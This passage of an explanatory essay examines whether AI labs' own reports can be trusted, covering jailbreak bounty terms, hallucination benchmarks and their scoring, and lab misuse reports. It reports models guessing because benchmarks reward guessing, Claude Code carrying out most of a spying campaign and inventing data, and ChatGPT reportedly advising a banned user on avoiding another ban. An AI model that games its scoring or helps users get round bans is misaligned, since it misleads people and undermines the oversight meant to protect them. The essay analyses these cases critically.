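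Non-disclosure agreements that cover findings as well as prompts can also hide partial successes. Suppose a lab truthfully announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but one entrant had got the model to answer nine of the ten questions. The entrant could not disclose that result. A narrower agreement could keep the prompts secret permanently but, after a fixed period, let testers confirm how far they got. Evaluators under contract to a lab face similar limits on what they may publish.

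### Researchers without an invitation

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise two safe harbours to people who test models without joining any programme. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from account bans. The technical one matters because a company can end a research project without going to court, just by closing an account. Many researchers supported the idea in an open letter.

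Under the May 2026 terms of its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Anthropic alone decides who qualifies ("in our sole determination"), and the safe-harbour clause doesn't mention account bans. Jailbreaks are also out of scope for the bounty, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email, so a researcher who studies them can't be sure that the promise applies.

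Researchers have had a clearer way to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable since the summer, when Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for them. OpenAI's public safety bounty may reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix, but the company decides case by case. Anyone with a general biology jailbreak has to apply to OpenAI's private programme and accept its non-disclosure agreement.

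In its security terms, Anthropic endorses researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has confirmed in writing that they may. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but sets no deadline for that confirmation. A researcher who never receives it must either stay silent or publish and risk losing the legal protection in the terms.

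## Can a lab's own hallucination benchmarks be trusted?

A lab sets the rules of its own hallucination benchmarks, as it does for its jailbreak bounties. It chooses the questions, the grading method and the headline figure, and it can switch tests when it releases its next model. These choices can make the same model look more or less truthful.

### How labs write and grade the questions

OpenAI's best-known test is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each has a single answer that should not change over time. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

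The writers also tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one got it wrong. SimpleQA is hard by design, so a model that gets half of it wrong probably makes far fewer mistakes in ordinary use. OpenAI checked 1,000 of the finished questions and estimated that about 3% had faults, such as more than one correct answer.

A separate model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The accuracy, error and abstention rates are the shares of all questions that receive each of those grades. This table shows some of the 2024 results, and its last column is the right answers minus the wrong ones.

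| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o scores 33 points higher than Claude 3 Haiku on accuracy. But if each wrong answer cancels out a right one, Haiku scores higher, even though it answers very few questions correctly.

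OpenAI also has an internal test called PersonQA, with questions on publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025) could find no further details about it.

Google DeepMind's FACTS tests cover more kinds of task. In the first, FACTS Grounding, a model summarises a document or answers questions about it without adding outside information. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) added three more in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. In Parametric, the model answers factual questions from memory; in Search, it can look things up; and in Multimodal, it answers questions about images. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four. Google keeps some of the questions private so that labs can't train on them, and Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, runs the tests.

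Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers for the Parametric test and grades every lab's results. Three outside annotators checked the drafted answers. Because a model might favour answers that resemble its own, Cheng and colleagues added graders from OpenAI and xAI, and found that the rankings stayed the same. In the Search test, Google removed questions that one of its models could answer without searching, which if anything made the test harder for Gemini.

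Short-answer tests are a poor guide to a model's accuracy in longer writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports that 16 models often gave inconsistent answers when asked for the same facts in separate questions and as part of longer requests. For example, a model might correctly state when Einstein was born but give a different date in an account of his life.

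### Why guessing pays

In September 2025, three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper traces invented facts to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

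Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests labs compete on rarely reward that. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

Suppose a model has probability c of being right if it answers. A right answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer also scores 0, guessing earns c points on average, so it always beats abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

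Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess then earns, on average,

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. A model that answers with confidence c then gains (c − t)/(1 − t) points on average, so answering raises its expected score only when c is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain.

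Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to match. They think extra hallucination tests would achieve little if the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Models may also need special training to follow such instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that one earlier training method failed to make a model behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes another.

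OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The last two columns of the table show scores out of 100 with penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
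| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older model is slightly more accurate than the newer one but makes almost three times as many errors. The newer model scores better if the benchmark deducts more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer.

The scoring argument is sound, but it also suited OpenAI, whose new small model would otherwise have looked slightly worse than the old one. It puts much of the blame on benchmarks shared across the field, although each lab decides how to train its own models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally.

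OpenAI had a reason to want everyone to change their scoring at the same time. A lab that trains its model to abstain when unsure will fall on accuracy leaderboards while its rivals keep guessing, much as a lab that watermarks its text may lose users to rivals that don't. But in its own announcements, any lab can publish a score that penalises wrong answers without waiting for the others.

### The bad result of April 2025

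In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both published rates were calculated that way, each model's accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 100%, but o1's add up to only 63%. The table therefore treats both rates as shares of all questions and the remainder as abstentions.

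| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Share of questions not answered correctly that got a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 | 75% |

For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. o1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer is likely to be that harmful for a journalist checking a biography, but less likely to be for someone who will verify every answer anyway.

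OpenAI said o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false. This fits the sharp fall in abstentions but doesn't explain what caused it. OpenAI said more research was needed.

OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. Limited knowledge explains why o4-mini got fewer answers right than o1, but not why it also abstained less often. OpenAI later reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a small model, abstained on half of the questions.

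OpenAI reported the result openly but did not draw attention to it. The figures appear on the card's fourth page, after the jailbreak tests, and the introduction doesn't mention them. The press made them much more prominent. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, TechCrunch was the first to report the result. Willison mentioned "dozens of headlines" and wasn't sure the change deserved them.

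This disclosure went against OpenAI's interest, since nobody outside the company could have run PersonQA to find the result. OpenAI also put the older model's better score in the same table. But according to Anand's list of labs' published scores, the company had already used PersonQA in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-4.5. Leaving the test out this time might have looked suspicious. Omissions are easier to notice when a lab reports the same test for every model than when it keeps changing tests.

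OpenAI opened a public web page for its models' hallucination rates and other safety results a month after the headlines, so the coverage didn't immediately make it more secretive. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the page was meant to supplement the system cards with continuing updates.

### Which tests did the labs keep?

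OpenAI has since moved away from both SimpleQA and PersonQA in its system cards. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* used only SimpleQA and reported that the updated model's hallucination rate had risen from 49% to 52%. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* describes a newer kind of test in which an AI grader with web access checks answers to thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only how the model handles conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models.

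| System card | Hallucination tests it reported |
|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | SimpleQA, among others |
| GPT-4.5, early 2025 | PersonQA, among others |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | SimpleQA and PersonQA |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA and newer tests |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | SimpleQA |
| GPT-5.2, late 2025 | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations flagged by users |

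Anthropic has relied partly on tests that other organisations designed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two question sets from Google and one from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The card also reports how often the model rejects questions based on false premises. Anthropic had made that test harder, so readers can't compare the scores with those in earlier cards.

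Google has mostly added to its tests or revised them. It updated the graders for FACTS Grounding and later combined that test with three others. It also corrected OpenAI's SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics in the original, and offers a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions.

A Gemini model came first when Google launched FACTS Grounding, SimpleQA Verified and the full FACTS suite. An OpenAI model had the highest accuracy in the paper that introduced SimpleQA. A lab may write a test for a skill it has just worked to improve, so these results don't show that the tests were unfair. But a lab can delay or abandon a benchmark on which its model does badly, and outsiders see only the benchmarks it launches.

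A lab can have good reasons to replace a test. Once most models get nearly everything right, the test no longer distinguishes between them. If the answers are online, a model may have learned them in training. The lab may also decide that obscure trivia has little to do with what its users ask.

These reasons apply to OpenAI's two old tests to different degrees. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that some models achieved nearly 100% accuracy on tests like SimpleQA, yet GPT-5 scored only 46% on SimpleQA in its system card. Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on Google's corrected version, according to the summary of Anthropic's card, so the test was still hard for a strong model in 2026. Leakage is a real concern for SimpleQA because its answers are public, but it is a poor explanation for dropping PersonQA, whose questions OpenAI never published.

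A better reason is that a conversation in which a user caught a mistake is much closer to ordinary use than a question about an engineering award. The new tests have also produced results unfavorable to OpenAI. Aigazine reports that 8.8% of GPT-5.1's responses had at least one major error, compared with 7.3% for GPT-5, though this comparison comes from the launch of GPT-5.2, which did better than both.

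A change of test can make progress look larger than it is. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of SimpleQA questions, while Aigazine reports that about 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were false on the newer test. Both figures may be correct, because the first is the share of wrong answers to deliberately hard questions and the second is the share of false individual claims in everyday conversations. A reader who sees the first figure and then the second could easily think that OpenAI had almost solved the problem.

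OpenAI could have prevented this confusion by reporting the old and new tests together for at least one model. It did something similar for medical advice in the Astra card, where it reported every version of HealthBench "for completeness" even though it thinks the original no longer tells the best models apart. OpenAI also says in the card that it dropped two security tests because recent models had saturated them, but it gives no reason in the hallucination section for leaving out SimpleQA and PersonQA.

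Because OpenAI changed its tests, nobody outside the company can track its models' hallucination rate from o1 to Astra on the same test. None of this proves that OpenAI dropped the old tests because of bad scores, and it may still run them privately. Labs can also use honesty tests to limit what they release.

### When the published figure changes

OpenAI changed the headline hallucination rate it reported for Astra twice within about a day of the model's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the launch post. The reported rate was 4.2% at first, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

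Both rates fell, but the temporary figures made the improvement look larger. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol in the original figures and about a fifth as often in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Some other changes to the post favoured a rival, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test.

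Whether ordinary variation could explain a fall from 4.2% to 2% depends heavily on the number of questions. With 300 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way from chance alone. With 5,000, the margin is about 0.6 points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items for this benchmark. Publishing that number would not have helped attackers or led to innocent users being accused, so the good reasons for keeping a jailbreak prompt or a detector private don't apply.

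Reuel and Hardy also said a lab can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score. Forlini found no proof that OpenAI had done so for the hallucination rate, and the company soon restored the higher figure. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, said last-minute score changes are common. Chen wants companies to state what they changed in the test whenever they revise a result. OpenAI did this later in September, when it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card and added a dated note explaining that it had misconfigured the test.

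### How much selective reporting can help

The best measurements of selective reporting come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and retract scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

A company can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high from luck alone.

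Access to the site's data can also give a company an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could raise a model's score by up to 112% on a test built from similar questions. The model does get better at questions like those, but the improvement may not carry over to other uses.

A lab could publish only its best hallucination result, just as it could publish only its best Chatbot Arena score, although Chatbot Arena measures what users like, which may have little to do with what is true. If a model's true hallucination rate is 4.2% and the lab tests it on ten separate sets of 300 questions, the lowest of the ten results will average about 2.4%. Rerunning the same 300 questions would usually produce less variation and so a smaller advantage. A lab that decides in advance which run it will publish gets no advantage.

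Meta denied that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

### Do independent tests agree with the labs?

Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises guessing. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

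The test also reports a "hallucination rate", but defines it differently from OpenAI. It divides wrong answers by all questions a model failed to answer correctly, whereas OpenAI's published figures appear to be a share of all questions. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. That happens to match the 49% in OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, although the questions differ. A headline comparing 81% with 49% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had hidden something.

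The last column of the PersonQA table uses the Artificial Analysis definition, which makes o3 look even worse than it did in the press.

But a low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. The main score has a similar weakness, because a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

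Google's results show how an accurate headline score can leave out a weakness. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the FACTS suite with 68.8%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it also came first on an outside test, AA-Omniscience, with 13 points. That supports Google's claim to be ahead, but The Decoder also reported that the model's hallucination rate remained high.

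Google's own paper contains the figures behind that criticism. On the Parametric test, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and abstained on only 1.4%, so more than nine in ten of its failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Google's headline score, however, counts the two as equally bad. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, Gemini 3 Pro would still come first on this test, but OpenAI's cautious GPT-5 mini would rise from fourteenth of fifteen models to seventh.

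The headline result also hides a decline. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted Gemini 3 Pro's gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Search and Parametric tests, but accuracy fell from 74.2% to 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, which measures how faithfully a model sticks to a document. A business that wants a model to summarise contracts might care more about that fall than about the overall average.

Claude 4.1 Opus came eleventh on Google's FACTS suite but led the independent AA-Omniscience test when that test launched, shortly before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. The penalty for errors explains only part of the difference, because FACTS also covers images, web searches and documents. A customer choosing a model therefore needs to know what each test covers as well as who ran it.

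Independent tests can also leak or become too easy. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, and keeps the rest private. A model trained on the public questions should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones, but the average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It showed the old and new scores together and explained that the models had not become worse.

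Astra led this leaderboard in September with 44 points, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This result supports OpenAI's claim that Astra was a strong model for factual questions, but it doesn't confirm the 4.2% hallucination rate, because only OpenAI can run the test that produced it.

By October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test with 54 points, and another version, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. Google had apparently trained its models to abstain much more often than Gemini 3 Pro. Public criticism based on an outside test may have encouraged this, though Google's own engineers could have seen the same weakness in the FACTS results.

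## What do labs' misuse reports show, and what do they leave out?

Nobody outside a lab can repeat the work behind its misuse reports, because the evidence is in customers' private conversations. Readers depend on the lab for the facts of each case and for the choice of cases. A lab's claims about hallucination are easier to check, because an outsider can write new questions to test them.

### How labs make a misuse report

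Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company usually handles misuse. Anthropic notices suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. The company bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers and policies, and shares what it learned with governments, other investigators and the public "when relevant".

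Labs' misuse reports cover only some of the abuse that occurs. A lab can't report abuse it never noticed, and some of what it does notice is ambiguous. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone", where a request could be either innocent or abusive. The lab then chooses which confirmed cases to publish. In the introduction to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found.

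OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024 and has changed their format several times. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covered ten cases, and its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covered seven. The company then described two groups of accounts in June 2026, one campaign in August and two in October. OpenAI had switched from large collections to shorter, more frequent reports, which explains the steep fall in case counts.

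Google's reports have a wider scope. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on abuse of the Gemini model, the group's own research, and break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. A later edition, "From Prompting to Autonomy", also covers other companies' AI tools. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, unlike a lab that has only its own chat logs. But the mix of sources and tools makes it harder to tell how much of the abuse involved Gemini.

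One of these reports describes what Google believes was the first case of an attacker using AI to develop a working exploit for a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed. Google said its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" a large attack. Google was right to be cautious, because there is no way to confirm that the attack would otherwise have happened.

### What the reports record

The reports give much more detail on some cases than on others. The table compares a romance scam from OpenAI's February 2026 report with a fake-news operation from Anthropic's September report.

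| | OpenAI: "Date Bait", a scam aimed at Indonesian men | Anthropic: fake news for rural Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | "A cluster", plus one business customer | 29 |
| How the lab found it | Not stated | Internal investigations |
| How long it lasted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harm | Probably hundreds of victims a month | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, with no sign of a wide audience |
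| Clues for other investigators | Names of the fake dating services | Names of the scripts and the format of their output |
| Total abuse on the platform | Not stated | Not stated |

The Bangladeshi operator's program produced 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic's minimum figures of 1,500, 300 and 1,500 are exactly a hundred times those numbers, so Anthropic probably counted the program's runs and multiplied rather than counting the output directly.

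OpenAI estimated the harm from the "Date Bait" scam mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it couldn't verify this. In another scam in the same report, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms provide outside evidence of that scam.

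The operators' own account is a particularly weak source when they are writing for their boss, because they have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign in Latin America that had used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI placed the campaign in Category Five of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. This was the highest rating OpenAI had given to an operation it disrupted.

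Anthropic uses the same scale, which helps readers compare the two companies' cases. It rated several influence operations in its September report as Category Two, meaning the content had not spread beyond the operators' own sites and accounts. Other researchers can partly check these ratings because social media posts are public, even when the chats behind them aren't.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) also gives a sample size in its examination of a fake think tank. Investigators reviewed 36 articles that the think tank's website linked to supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Misuse reports rarely give the total from which their cases are drawn.

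### Why forty cases can't show a trend

By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began publishing misuse reports. Suppose another lab publishes 40 cases every year because its investigators only have time to write up that many. The table shows three very different things that could have happened by the second year.

| | Abusive operations | Share the lab detects | Detected | Published |
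|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40 |
| Second year, if abuse doubles | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 40 |
| Second year, if detection improves | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Second year, if abuse halves and detection improves further | 500 | 40% | 200 | 40 |

Publishing the number of detected operations would help only a little, because that number is 200 in all three versions of the second year. Outsiders also need an estimate of how much the lab misses. The lab could get one by asking trusted testers to imitate 400 abusive operations each year without warning the investigators. If the lab caught about 40 of them in the first year and 80 in the second, its detection rate would have roughly doubled. Real criminals might behave differently from the testers, but this test would be far more informative than another 40 stories.

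In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They concluded that more attackers were using AI and that their activity was becoming more dangerous.

The rise in the share is not evidence for the first of those conclusions, because a share can grow without any increase in the number of attackers. If investigators documented 300 low-risk and 150 riskier accounts in the first half of a year, then 118 low-risk and 150 riskier accounts in the second, the share of riskier accounts would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in their number.

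Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Of the accounts Anthropic had banned, they also studied only those with enough detail to classify. They found that attackers' requests shifted from writing malicious software towards work inside networks they had already entered. This supports the idea that the attacks became more serious, but the evidence comes from the same selected accounts.

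Anthropic says its transparency pages list government requests for data by half-year, along with threat reports. The pages have also given the number of accounts Anthropic banned and the number of appeals it upheld. But the ban total combines every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts belonged to spies, fraudsters or people who had only used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

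### Which cases suit the lab?

Almost every published case ends with the lab catching somebody. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in its September report. In one case, however, its first lead was a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Without the tip, the account might have gone unnoticed, and nobody can count similar operations that no outsider was investigating.

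Anthropic says it stopped a network of about 70 fake news sites early, before the sites built a real audience, but by then they had published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic dates signs of coordination among the sites to 11 September 2025, and its report covers activity it disrupted from December onwards. If its staff noticed the signs at the time, they took at least eleven weeks to shut the network down.

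The same report says that its cases involved Anthropic's older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one, a case of model copying, involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. The newer safeguards may well have helped keep that number low, but the public could also use Fable for only about two of the nine months in the report, because of its launch and suspension in June.

Anthropic gives its fullest figures for abuse that harms its own business. It accuses several Chinese companies of illicit distillation, the secret, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. It counted more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it banned the accounts associated with suspected members of the hacking group ShinyHunters, who stole millions of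 payment card records from one company, but it does not say how many accounts there were.

One innocent explanation is that copying a model through distillation happens on Anthropic's own servers, where requests are easy to count, while most of the damage from a break-in happens elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that distillation endangers the public because the copied model lacks Claude's safeguards. Even so, the figures show that a lab can publish the number of accounts, the volume of requests and the dates for a category of abuse when it chooses to.

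OpenAI also had an interest in the subject of its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, because it needs data centres. The report describes accounts, probably from China, that posted claims about data centres raising American families' electricity bills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed "recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry".

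OpenAI may have described the accounts accurately. It also called the debate legitimate, and The Next Web (2026) reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects, worth more than $150 billion, in 2025. But a reader who saw only the headline could conclude that much of the opposition was Chinese, and two clusters of banned accounts are too little evidence for that. A lab can influence a political argument just by choosing which real cases to publish.

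Journalists can add to the flattering effect. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) led with the model's refusal to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI's report, the user who made that request also had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, and the smear campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

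These reports include more unflattering detail than we would expect if labs disclosed only what made them look good. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude helping to steal more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

### The espionage report of November 2025

The claims in Anthropic's best-known misuse report are dramatic and hard for outsiders to judge. In November 2025, the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic said this was the first reported case of its kind.

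According to the news site BleepingComputer, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report's lack of indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file names, that let other organisations check their own systems for the same attackers. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, suggested that the company was frightening people to win regulation that would hurt open models.

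The criticism about evidence is stronger than the criticism about motive. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, so other security teams could not confirm the attack or protect themselves from the attackers. Anthropic had good reason not to name the victims, and it may have shared the indicators privately with them and the authorities, but other defenders learned little of practical use.

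The estimate of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. A program can take thousands of small steps in the time a person takes to make one decision, so a count of steps will make almost any automated attack look as if the AI did nearly everything. Anthropic had to correct a related claim in its announcement, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

However, Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data during the operation, which made fully automated attacks harder. A company interested only in advertising its model's power could have left that out.

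Anthropic's later publications answer part of the criticism. Guru and colleagues largely agree with Beaumont and others that the attackers used ordinary tools. The group used 30 known techniques, about the same number as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. Guru and colleagues argue that the case was unusual because the AI linked those techniques and decided what to try next, although a person still directed the final removal of data. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. But Anthropic devised the score, which gives extra points for using tools that can automate actions, such as Claude Code, so it isn't independent evidence that automation made the attack exceptional.

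The September 2026 report does more to address the complaint about evidence. It includes indicators for many of its cases, and some of its findings overlap with other companies' work. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and says Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July. This gives outsiders something to check and suggests that labs can publish technical evidence without exposing their customers, though it doesn't prove the claims from November 2025.

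### When a lab sees danger and doesn't call the police

Misuse reports usually treat banning an account as the end of the case. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not alerted the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. After the attack, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account in June 2025. It said the conversations had not met its standard for referring them to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

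The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban, and OpenAI later found a second account. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says the chatbot reportedly gave advice on avoiding another ban. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the journalist who obtained some of the conversations was still seeking answers from OpenAI in September.

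People disagree about who decided not to call the police, and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that safety staff recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked them. OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed on 21 September, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If either account is right, people responsible for the company's reputation or business overruled its safety staff. But both are allegations by parties suing OpenAI.

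OpenAI could have had a good reason to limit its reports to police. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts, write crime novels with them and ask them about the news, and a company that reports too readily will bring armed officers to the homes of innocent users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. If human reviewers keep all 90 real cases and dismiss 98% of the false alarms, the company will report about 200 innocent people along with the 90 dangerous ones.

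A visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Users who expect a police visit may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to get help. In August 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, although it said it might refer threats against others.

The privacy argument against sharing the conversations with police was weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case than in most, because staff had already read them and judged them serious enough for a ban. Police may know things that a lab doesn't, such as earlier calls to the same address, so a conversation that seems vague to the lab can mean more to them. Police can also misuse what they receive, so there is reason to send them only the relevant messages and to record each referral.

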